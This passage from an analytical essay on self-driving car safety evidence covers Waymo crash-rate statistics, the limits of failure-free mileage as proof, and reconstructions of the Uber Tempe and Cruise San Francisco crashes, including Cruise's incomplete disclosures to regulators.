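The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, did its own comparison. According to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS researchers started with the 2021 to 2024 crash reports that companies must file with the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). They removed hundreds of duplicates, as well as incidents that happened with the automation off or away from public roads, or that were not really crashes. They then judged which of the remaining 736 crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and kept 22 per cent.

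Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68 per cent fewer than human drivers. Allowing only for chance variation in the count of 64, the reduction could be between about 59 and 75 per cent. Waymo's cars had 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71 per cent fewer in Los Angeles, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

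These figures include crashes that only damaged property, so they needn't match Waymo's. For injury crashes, IIHS found a reduction of 81 per cent, almost the same as Waymo's 82 per cent. This is the best outside support for Waymo's figures, but it isn't fully independent because IIHS relied on mileage that Waymo published voluntarily. No other driverless company publishes its mileage, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any of them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) doesn't need mileage because it compares the mix of crash types. Its results are consistent with the rate studies, with intersection and single-vehicle crashes making up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars. However, the mix alone can't show whether the total number of crashes is low.

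The Verge Today (2026) reports several objections from Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American campaign group, along with Waymo's replies. One objection is that robotaxis often travel empty, so there are fewer people in them to hurt. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash and that its airbags deploy even in an empty car. The 93 per cent fall in pedestrian crashes supports Waymo on this point, since a pedestrian is just as exposed to an empty car as to an occupied one.

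The group also objects that Waymo's mileage is a tiny fraction of the 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drove in 2023. This is a weak objection for injuries, because the precision of the comparison depends on how many crashes Waymo has had and how large the difference in crash rates is, and hardly at all on how much other people drive. Similarly, a pollster does not need a bigger sample for a bigger country. The objection is a good one for deaths, since Waymo has almost none to count.

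The same distinction resolves much of a dispute from early 2026. Zipper (2026) argued in a Bloomberg article that *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. A reply, *We Absolutely Do Know That Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026), put Waymo's risk of a serious crash 80 to 90 per cent below that of human drivers. The reply is right about injuries on the streets where Waymo drives, but Zipper is still right that we don't know whether robotaxis are safer when it comes to deaths.

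### What a record without deaths would prove

Suppose that an event has the same small probability p on every mile, and that the miles are independent. The probability of no event in n miles is

(1 − p)^n

To find the highest rate that fits a clean record reasonably well, set this probability to 5 per cent and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For a small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the real rate were higher than 3/n, a record this clean would turn up less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call 3/n the 95 per cent upper limit. A fleet with no deaths in 30 million miles could claim only that its death rate is at most one per 10 million miles, a limit far above the death rate for human drivers.

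Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to travel without a death just to show that they are no worse. When the paper was published, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million autonomous miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have needed 12.5 years to cover the full distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars' safety through test driving before selling them.

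Waymo's 271.3 million miles nearly match that figure. The fleet drove about 100 million of those miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace it would have passed 275 million in early July. But Waymo accumulated the miles over years of carrying passengers, so the conclusion about proof before release still stands.

The 275 million figure also applies only if there were no deaths, and Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes. Its three crashes with serious injury or death may include fatal ones. The next table shows the limit for each possible number of fatal crashes.

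| Deaths in 271.3 million miles | Upper limit per 100 million miles | Miles needed to get the limit down to 1.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 275 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 578 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 711 million |

A single death adds 160 million miles to the requirement, even if the Waymo car was not at fault. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) describes such a case in Dallas in August, outside the dates and cities that Waymo's comparison covers. A count that ignores fault, as the human benchmark does, has to include this death.

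Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet 20 per cent better than human drivers needs about 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating the improvement. Estimating a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20 per cent takes 8.8 billion miles. Waymo has driven about 2 to 3 per cent of either distance. But a large improvement is easier to demonstrate. If Waymo's death rate were 80 per cent below the human one, it would have an 87 per cent chance of no more than two deaths in 578 million miles, which would be few enough to show that its cars are better than human drivers. At its recent pace, Waymo will reach that distance around the end of 2027.

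The benchmark of 1.09 is rough because it is a national average from 2013 that includes rural roads and freeways, and because it counts people killed, while Waymo counts vehicles in crashes. Waymo advises against using national averages for this reason, and agrees that it has not driven enough miles for a significant result on deaths. In the meantime, it points to simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who caused it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are useful evidence of a different kind, but they depend on the simulator, as Schiaparelli's landing did.

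### What the calculation takes for granted

The 3/n rule assumes that every mile carries the same risk. Jones (2025), in the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who defends Kalra and Paddock's conclusion on the condition that the car and the way people use it stay the same and that failure-free miles are the only evidence.

Driving conditions change, and Waymo's record doesn't cover all of them. It comes from cities with little snow, so it is not evidence about driving in snow, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars use only roads Waymo has mapped beforehand. The miles are also not fully independent. Keeley's worry about identical machines applies here, because one unusual event, such as a flood, can put dozens of cars in the same situation on the same evening. The miles driven without incident before that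 evening would have suggested that the fleet had far more varied experience than it did.

The software changes even more often. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield et al., 2021) states that test miles support a reliability claim only if the car ran the same version throughout, and warns that frequent updates may make the necessary testing infeasible. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases. If one release drove 10 million miles without a death, those miles alone would put the upper limit on its death rate at 30 per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate.

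The pooled record can therefore hide a bad release. Suppose an update made the cars ten times as deadly as human drivers. Over their first 10 million miles with the update, which the whole fleet now covers in less than three weeks, the cars would be involved in 1.09 deaths on average, with a 34 per cent chance of none. If there were none, Waymo would add 10 million miles without a death to its total, and the calculated limit would improve.

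Waymo replies that dividing the data by release would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that researchers routinely pool different versions of other safety technology, such as automatic braking. Before a release goes on the road, Waymo decides whether it is safe enough using a safety case, a structured argument backed by test results. The crash record is used afterwards to check that process. This approach is reasonable, but it means that the assurance that a new release is safe comes mainly from a design review.

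Injury crashes are frequent enough to show whether the assumption of a steady rate is badly wrong. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes was 80 per cent at 7.1 million miles, 80 per cent at 96 million and 82 per cent at 271 million, through many releases and several new cities. A release that doubled the injury crash rate would produce about 13 crashes in 10 million miles instead of the usual 7, which a careful analyst might notice within a few weeks. But a steady injury rate doesn't guarantee a steady death rate, because rare high-speed failures could cause more deaths without visibly changing the injury rate.

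The rule also requires a complete count. If a fleet had one unrecorded death, its real limit would be 4.74/n instead of 3/n, which is more than 50% higher. NHTSA's reporting order makes it unlikely that a fatal crash involving a Waymo would go unrecorded, but classifying crashes still takes judgement. Waymo puts a crash in the serious-injury category only once it has obtained the police report, and marks it "unknown" until then. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records don't include untouched vehicles either. That keeps the comparison fair, but it excludes any crash in which a robotaxi stopped suddenly and made two other cars collide. Crashes involving mechanical failures do count. The injury crashes in Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* include one in which a wheel came off.

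### How much old evidence carries over

Discarding all earlier miles after every update would be too strict, because most of the software stays the same, and much of what makes a car drive well in Phoenix is probably useful in Atlanta. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows how to give earlier miles partial credit. An assessor states a few beliefs that the evidence can justify, such as 90 per cent confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. Many probability distributions fit those beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

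*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that has driven in a city through the winter. The assessor divides driving into short episodes, called scenarios, and wants to claim that the car will fail in fewer than one in 1,000 of them in summer. The assessor starts out 80 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 in each season, and 90 per cent confident that the car does no worse in summer than in winter, partly because difficult scenarios make up 9 per cent of summer driving, compared with 14 per cent of winter driving.

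After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the method gives at least 84.4 per cent confidence in the claim. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to 89.9 per cent, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would in this example. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it can't remove the doubt about whether summer is no worse than winter.

The ratio of about eight to one applies only to this example and would be different for Waymo. The example also assumes that the software doesn't change. For a new release, the argument depends on the belief that the release is no worse than the last one, and that belief can be wrong, as it was when Boeing's engineers expanded MCAS and kept the old failure analysis. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a better basis for the belief is a simple safety system, separate from the machine-learned parts, that can stop the car. If that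 system stays the same and catches most failures, the overall rate may stay roughly constant while the rest of the software changes.

An operator can also limit what it risks on the belief by deploying in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes research on this approach, in which the operator limits the risk at first and makes more confident predictions as evidence of safe driving grows. Waymo's early evidence from Atlanta, a new city, shows 7 injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 56. Its advantage in common crashes clearly carried over, but the Atlanta mileage alone proves almost nothing about deaths.

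### Finding a fault by sampling trips

Crash counts also miss dangerous driving that happens to end well. To find that, somebody has to look at the trips themselves, and a fleet makes far too many for people to watch them all. Suppose that reviewers inspect a randomly chosen share f of trips, and that a fault shows on k trips. Each faulty trip escapes inspection with probability 1 − f, and all k escape with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of catching the fault at least once is therefore

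1 − (1 − f)^k

If reviewers inspect 1 per cent of trips, a common fault that shows on 300 trips in a month has a 95 per cent chance of appearing in the sample. A rare fault that shows on 3 trips has a 3 per cent chance, and reviewers would have to inspect 63 per cent of all trips to raise that to 95 per cent.

They may also review a faulty trip and miss the fault. If they recognise it with probability d, each faulty trip leads to a discovery with probability f × d, and the formula becomes 1 − (1 − fd)^k.

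| Fault | Reviewer always recognises it | Reviewer recognises it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Common, 300 trips | 95% | 78% |
| Rare, 3 trips | 3% | 1.5% |

The figures in the last column hold only if the reviewer has an independent chance of spotting the fault on each faulty trip. Often nobody has thought of the fault, as with most of the failures that Wu's audit missed. Then d is zero on every trip, and a bigger sample doesn't help. When people know what to look for, searching for it works better than random sampling. If software can pick out the few hundred trips a month that passed a closed road, a reviewer can watch all of them.

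In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites, as Miller (2026) reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. That same month Waymo (2026) announced that its cars had 94 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Both reports can be true, because a car that enters a construction site and hits nothing adds no crash to the record, and ramps usually lead to freeways, which the comparison leaves out. Waymo's cars also passed stopped school buses illegally while the fleet's averages were excellent.

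Even a behaviour that injures people can barely change the average. One that caused an injury crash every 50 million miles would raise Waymo's injury crash rate from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles, and the published reduction would still round to 82 per cent.

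## The Uber crash in Tempe and the reconstruction of a machine's decision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. Averages like Waymo's can show how often a fleet crashes, but not why a particular crash happened. To explain this one, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software detected, predicted and decided in the last six seconds before impact.

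The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with cameras, radars and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Street lights lit the road, and there was no crosswalk where Herzberg crossed.

### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path or action |
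|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | radar detects her, no path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | other | lidar detects her, standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | moving along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between standing still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | standing still |
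| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane; too late to steer around her, so software recognises an emergency and starts a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | delay ends; alarm sounds and software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | operator takes the steering wheel |

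The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had already slowed by a few miles per hour, but mainly because it was approaching a right turn.

### Why the predictions were wrong

Uber's software predicted where an object would go from the usual goal of that type of object and from its tracking history, meaning the places where the sensors had already detected it. When an object's label changed, the software treated the object as new and ignored its history.

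Judging by the lane widths, Herzberg was walking at about 1.7 metres per second. In the 1.4 seconds after the radar first detected her, she moved more than two metres towards the car's lane, and a straight line through her positions would have led into it. But the system had changed its label for her twice by then, and each time it discarded her earlier positions.

Without a history, the software had to rely on the label to predict where Herzberg would go, and none of its predictions called for braking. An object labeled "other" had no goal, so the software assumed it would stay where it was and disregarded it unless it was directly in the car's path. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane had the goal of following that lane, so whenever one of those labels lasted long enough, the software predicted that Herzberg would travel parallel to the car.

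The designers had also programmed the software not to give pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were near a crosswalk. The software could still predict such a crossing from a person's measured movement, but only if it kept labelling the person a pedestrian, and it never gave Herzberg that label. The NTSB says this was because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. That is hard to reconcile with its own description of the design, in which the software labelled an object before giving it a goal. The lack of a crossing goal explains why the software might have mispredicted the path of someone it had labelled a pedestrian, but it doesn't explain why Herzberg never received that label.

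Appicharla (2024), in *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison*, fairly objects that the inquiry never established why the labels kept changing, or whether the software's training data lacked something. A reviewer conducting what Keeley calls a high-level audit would find that Herzberg was among the inputs for more than five seconds, and a detailed audit would also reveal the discarded history. Explaining the labels, however, would have required further investigation of the machine-learned components that produced them.

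### Why neither braking system stopped the car

Uber's software defined an emergency as any situation where avoiding a crash would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) or braking that built up faster than a set rate. In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression", while it checked whether the hazard was real and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber feared that without this delay, false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

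According to the NTSB, the software did not alert the operator until the delay ended, a fifth of a second before the impact. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes the alert as coming when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could avoid the crash within its limits. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow the car gradually, without trying to make the impact less severe.

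The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off whenever Uber's software took control. Uber and Volvo said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and because the brakes had no way to choose between commands from two systems. By the time Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had solved both problems by moving its radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system would have priority.

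### What the log recorded and what investigators inferred

The times, labels, predicted paths and commands in the table come from the car's log, which Uber supplied along with a playback of the sensor data. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a working document from the inquiry, lists an Uber manager and a Volvo director as members of the group that studied the software. As with Boeing's delegated staff, their employers had an interest in the result. Volvo's recorders confirmed the car's movements, but there was no second record of the labels and predictions. An inquiry like this therefore depends on the company handing over everything, which Cruise, another robotaxi company, later failed to do.

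A camera inside the car showed the operator looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. Her last such glance began about six seconds before the impact and lasted five. The camera did not show her phone, but records from a streaming service showed that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip. Investigators concluded from the footage and the records that the phone had distracted her.

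She told them the phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet. The tablet's log recorded no interaction in the last 19 minutes. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) reports that she also claimed Uber had told her to continuously monitor a work channel on Slack, a messaging service. Uber said she was supposed to do so only when she wasn't driving. She also believed the automatic braking was on. The car's log can't show what Uber had told her.

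Investigators also had to infer what an attentive driver would have done. Four days after the crash, at the same time of night, a police officer drove the car slowly towards a colleague who wore dark clothes and held a bicycle. The officer could see the colleague from 194 metres away, but this distance is probably generous because the officer knew where to look. The NTSB relied more on the geometry of the road. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, 74 metres away, with Herzberg in plain view. The NTSB allowed 2.1 seconds for a full stop and calculated that a driver had to start braking within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve. This limit is cautious because a car that began braking 2.1 seconds before the impact would have had about 40 metres left and needed only about 21 to stop.

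### Changing one feature at a time

A counterfactual test checks whether the crash would still have happened if one feature had been different. An investigator changes that feature, holds everything else fixed, and calculates or simulates the result.

The log contains enough information for a rough test of Uber's braking rules. When the software detected the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and already slowing a little for the turn. The next table shows how fast the car would have been going at the point of impact under different rules, assuming the brakes responded instantly.

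| Change to the braking rules | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| None | 39 mph |
| Remove the one-second delay | slightly below 39 mph |
| Remove the delay and allow hard braking to soften a crash | about 30 mph |
| Also let the braking build up four times as fast, as Uber later did | about 22 mph |
| Full braking at once, at the 0.92 g that police measured on that road | stops just short |

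Removing the delay alone would have achieved little. The software would have sounded the alarm a second earlier, which might have helped the operator, but it still would not have braked hard because it could not have avoided the crash within its limits. An investigator who tested only the delay might wrongly conclude that it was harmless.

Volvo simulated what its own system would have done. It tried 20 versions of Herzberg's walk, varying her speed and angle, and the car avoided her in 17. In those runs, the car began braking 1.4 seconds before the original impact, which gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo was testing its own product. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got similar results on a closed track, where a real car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed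 significantly.

Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through the software it was using in September 2018. This version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away, predicted that she would cross, and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The result is encouraging, but it is a narrow test of the remedy. The new version contained many changes, and the test doesn't show which of them mattered. Uber's engineers had also known about this crash for six months while they worked on the software, so success on the case they knew best is weak evidence of how it would handle the next unusual pedestrian.

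A more systematic version of the method comes from Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*. They use the Tempe crash to illustrate the problem. The log shows that the predicted path was wrong, but the fault could lie in the prediction component, in the labels it received, or in a planner that could not deal with jaywalkers. Their tool works on crashes that happen inside a simulator, where the true position and future path of every object are known:

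1. It replaces the output of every component except the planner with the correct values and runs the scenario again. If the car still crashes, the planner is at fault.
2. Otherwise it corrects one component at a time until the crash disappears.
3. It then searches for the last moment at which correct output from that component would still have prevented the crash.

Two runs of the same scenario are never identical, so the tool matches moments between them by the car's position, speed and acceleration. It identified the right component for every bug in a set of real bugs, and the right message in more than 98 per cent of cases when Wan and colleagues also inserted their own faults.

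The tool would have trouble with the Tempe crash because correcting either the labels or the predictions would probably have saved Herzberg. In such a case, the tool reports the first component whose correction prevents the crash. It tests the perception component, which produces the labels, before the prediction component, so it would attribute the crash to perception only because of that order.

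People arguing about the crash had the same difficulty. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) reports that the police at first blamed Herzberg for crossing illegally, while Volvo pointed out that Uber had switched off Volvo's braking system. Velodyne, which made the lidar, replied that its sensor could detect a pedestrian but didn't control the brakes. As *Designing Accountable Systems* notes, these are counterfactual claims. They can all be true, because several changes would each have prevented the crash. A simulation can identify those changes, but who should have made them depends on each party's duties.

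### From the operator to the company and the state

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation because her phone had distracted her. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators and its lack of measures against automation complacency, which is people's tendency to stop watching a machine closely when it rarely fails. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

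The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one to run more cars. A new tablet made it easier to report unusual events, but the remaining operator now had to report them as well as watch the road. Uber had no safety division or dedicated safety manager, so the head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, was responsible for safety.

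Marc Green, an expert on vision and human error, criticises the verdict in *Death By Uber 4*. He writes that the inquiry recognised that an operator would inevitably lose vigilance after so many routine trips, and then inexplicably named the operator as the probable cause. He has a point, since the NTSB itself wrote that humans are "very poor at this task". The operator did choose to watch television, and an attentive one would probably have prevented the crash. But replacing her would have left the next operator with the same tedious job and nobody checking on them. According to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019), the board approved the probable cause unanimously, yet its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber.

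The wording matters less than it would in a court because the NTSB doesn't assign legal blame, and the law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with Herzberg's family (Ryan et al., 2024, *What's my role?*).

Nobody outside Uber had reviewed the test programme before it began. Arizona did not require companies to apply if they tested with a person in the car. NHTSA, the federal regulator, invited companies to submit a safety self-assessment, but did not require one or evaluate those it received. Sixteen companies had submitted one by the time of the NTSB report, while California alone had issued 62 permits for testing with an operator.

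The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make these assessments mandatory and evaluate them. It asked Arizona to require an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts examine the application before granting a permit. It asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same, and told Uber to finish setting up a formal safety management system. Pennsylvania had already introduced a voluntary application process, partly because of the crash. All six companies that applied had to supply more information before they received a permit, which suggests that the reviewers read the applications.

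### What earlier reviews could have found

Many of these findings look obvious now. Appicharla warns of hindsight bias, in which people who know the outcome exaggerate what others should have anticipated. He also describes outcome bias, which is judging a decision by its result instead of by how well it was made. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, may have shown both biases when he called the crash "predictable and avoidable" in a statement attached to the report.

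One way to guard against this is to ask what evidence existed before 18 March. By that standard, a design review should have caught the lack of a crossing goal. Uber trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies, partly to prepare them for jaywalkers, and operators met real jaywalkers on the road. A reviewer who compared the hazards in the training course with the goals in the software would have noticed the gap without knowing about the crash.

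A design review could also have revealed the discarded history, because an engineer who changed a simulated pedestrian's label halfway across the road would have seen the predicted path reset. The braking rules were a deliberate choice, so a reviewer needed only to ask what the car would do if it recognised a hazard too late. It would rely on an operator it had not yet warned, an assumption similar to the one Boeing had made about pilots.

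The one-second delay is easier to defend. The NTSB accepts that such a delay may be reasonable in experimental software that produces false alarms, and Uber's earlier crashes gave it some reason to avoid sudden braking. Other vehicles hit Uber's cars from behind in 25 of the 37 incidents that involved the cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. Uber's mistake was to combine the delay with a rule against braking just to make a crash less severe, while also switching off Volvo's system and removing the second operator.

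Uber's crash history gave little warning about pedestrians, because its cars had not hit any. Videos of its operators revealed more, though Uber checked them infrequently and usually after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 operators breaking its phone policy and dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had watched a video of the operator involved in this crash. On her first lap that evening, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. If she already had this habit, a routine review of her earlier trips might well have revealed it.

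A design review would probably have missed that the software would keep changing its label for a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night. A track test might have shown this if someone had thought to test that combination. Otherwise, the best chance of finding the problem was to search the logs of ordinary trips for objects whose labels kept changing.

### How common the fault was

The inquiry could not determine how often the software lost track of people in this way. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash. One fatal collision in 50,000 trips is compatible with a long-run rate between about one in 9,000 and one in 2 million trips, under the same Poisson calculation and assumptions as for Waymo. The estimate is probably too high, because nobody would have chosen this route for the calculation without the crash.

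Trips are also the wrong thing to count, since on most of them nobody may have crossed in front of the car. A useful rate would be how often the software changed a person's label and discarded their history when they crossed away from a crosswalk. It might have been possible to calculate this from Uber's stored logs, but the NTSB report doesn't include it. The evidence about phones also lacks a total, because Uber kept records only of the video checks that found a violation. The 18 cases could have come from 20 checks or 2,000.

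## The Cruise crash in San Francisco and the evidence left out

The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash because Uber handed over the car's log. On 2 October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, which was about 79 per cent owned by General Motors (GM), hit a pedestrian in San Francisco. The car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while pulling over. She suffered serious injuries. Cruise briefed five groups of officials the next day and did not volunteer to any of them that the car had dragged her.

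Cruise later hired two firms to investigate. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, analysed what the car did, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise told the authorities. Cruise (2024) published both reports in a filing to one of its regulators, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC).

### Why the car moved again

The woman was crossing against a red light. A Nissan with a human driver hit her in the next lane, threw her into the path of the Cruise car and left the scene. Exponent timed the events from the moment the Cruise car hit her:

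| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | the Nissan hits her at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | she lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | the Cruise car starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | the Cruise car hits her at about 19 mph |
| 1.8 | it stops for less than a tenth of a second, then moves off again |
| 5.8 | the software detects a problem with a wheel and orders a stop |
| 8.8 | the car stops for good |

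After a collision, Cruise's software chose a response based partly on where on the car the impact occurred. A frontal impact with a person called for an emergency stop. After a side impact, the car pulled over to the outermost lane to get out of traffic.

The software located the impact by looking up where it had last tracked nearby objects. The woman was lying face down in front of the car, but the lidars used for this detected only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

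An error in the car's map contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, so it had no need to move, but the map mislabeled the edge of that lane.

The software never identified that a person was under the car. A side camera showed her legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not track them. The car stopped after 20 feet only because its left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software classified as a malfunction. Cruise's chief executive reportedly told colleagues that the car could otherwise have kept driving for up to 100 feet or a full block, searching for a place to pull over.

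Engineers might have found this flaw before release through fault injection, by deleting the software's record of a person's position just before a simulated impact and checking whether the car stayed still. Cruise recalled 950 driving systems in November 2023 and said its new software would have kept the car stationary that night. Like Uber's rerun of the Tempe data, that tests the repair only on the crash the engineers knew best.

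### What Cruise knew and what it told officials

Within minutes of the crash, Cruise had a 14-second video that ended before the dragging. The car's full recording, 45 seconds from nine cameras, was ready at 2:14 the next morning, but Cruise's system did not notify anyone until 6:28. By then an engineering director had worked out from other data that the car had moved with the woman underneath, and posted this in the company's emergency chat channel at 3:45. Senior leaders discussed it at a 6:45 meeting. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees had received this information before the briefings began.

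| Officials | Briefing on 3 October | When they received the full video |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | 9:05: Cruise played the full video over a poor connection | not sent, as far as the inquiry found |
| NHTSA | 10:30: the video kept freezing, and the presenter once paused it after the impact and did not restart it | 13:40 the same day |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and Highway Patrol | 11:30: most Cruise participants recalled the full video, but the DMV said the footage ended at the first stop | 13 October |
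| CPUC | about 12:30: a phone call, in which Cruise says it offered to show the video and the CPUC's analyst says it did not | 19 October |
| City transport agency, police and fire department | 15:30: the full video played without trouble, officials asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath, and Cruise said yes | shown repeatedly at the briefing |

Cruise treated journalists differently. On the afternoon of 3 October, it was still showing them a video that ended at about the moment its car hit the woman. It also told them that the car had come to "a complete stop immediately after impacting" her. By then, its leaders knew that this account was incomplete at best.

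Cruise also had to send NHTSA written reports. The first, which Cruise filed at 14:37 on 3 October, left out the dragging. The paralegal who drafted it said he did not know about the dragging. Cruise's policy required a senior lawyer to approve the report. According to notes of a meeting that morning, that lawyer had called the car's second movement the "biggest issue". In the ten-day report, Cruise repeated its account and stated that there were no updates. It first described the second movement in a report on 3 November, after GM had pressed it to do so.

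The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October on the grounds that the cars might not respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians and that Cruise had failed to disclose the second movement. The DMV said it had learned of that movement from another government agency.

### Whether Cruise meant to mislead

Cruise's staff told Quinn Emanuel that they had intended to disclose everything by playing the full video. They said they had expected officials to notice the second movement and ask about it, but internet problems disrupted the plan. Executives were also preoccupied with correcting news stories that wrongly blamed Cruise's car for the first impact and did not mention the Nissan.

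Some employees argued that NHTSA wanted the written reports only as notice that a crash had happened. Quinn Emanuel rejected that argument because NHTSA asks for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details" on its form.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. Its best argument is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within three hours of the briefing and answered the city officials' questions, which would be odd if it were trying to hide the dragging. But employees recalled hearing that someone at the DMV meeting had said afterwards that Cruise was lucky nobody had asked. Quinn Emanuel replied that relief after the meeting does not prove an earlier intent to mislead. That is true, but the remark suggests that somebody at Cruise knew the DMV had missed the dragging, and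 Cruise waited ten days before sending the DMV the video.

In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty under a federal *Consent Order*, in which NHTSA asserted that Cruise had known about the dragging when it filed both incomplete reports. Cruise also reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them.

In November, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise had accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Prosecutors agreed to defer the criminal case for three years. In return, Cruise had to pay a $500,000 fine, run a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. Prosecutors credited the company for cooperating, which included publishing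 Quinn Emanuel's findings.

The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to. In its summary, Cruise described Quinn Emanuel's finding on intent as one about the spoken briefings, whereas the criminal charge concerned the written report. But the firm had attributed the written omissions to misunderstanding and weak supervision, and Cruise later admitted to something worse. A company may accept a charge to avoid a trial, and the prosecutors' announcement did not identify anyone who had meant to obstruct NHTSA. I would still give the admission more weight than a finding by a firm that Cruise hired, which did not interview any regulators and could not make former employees talk.

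### What a review after an event depends on

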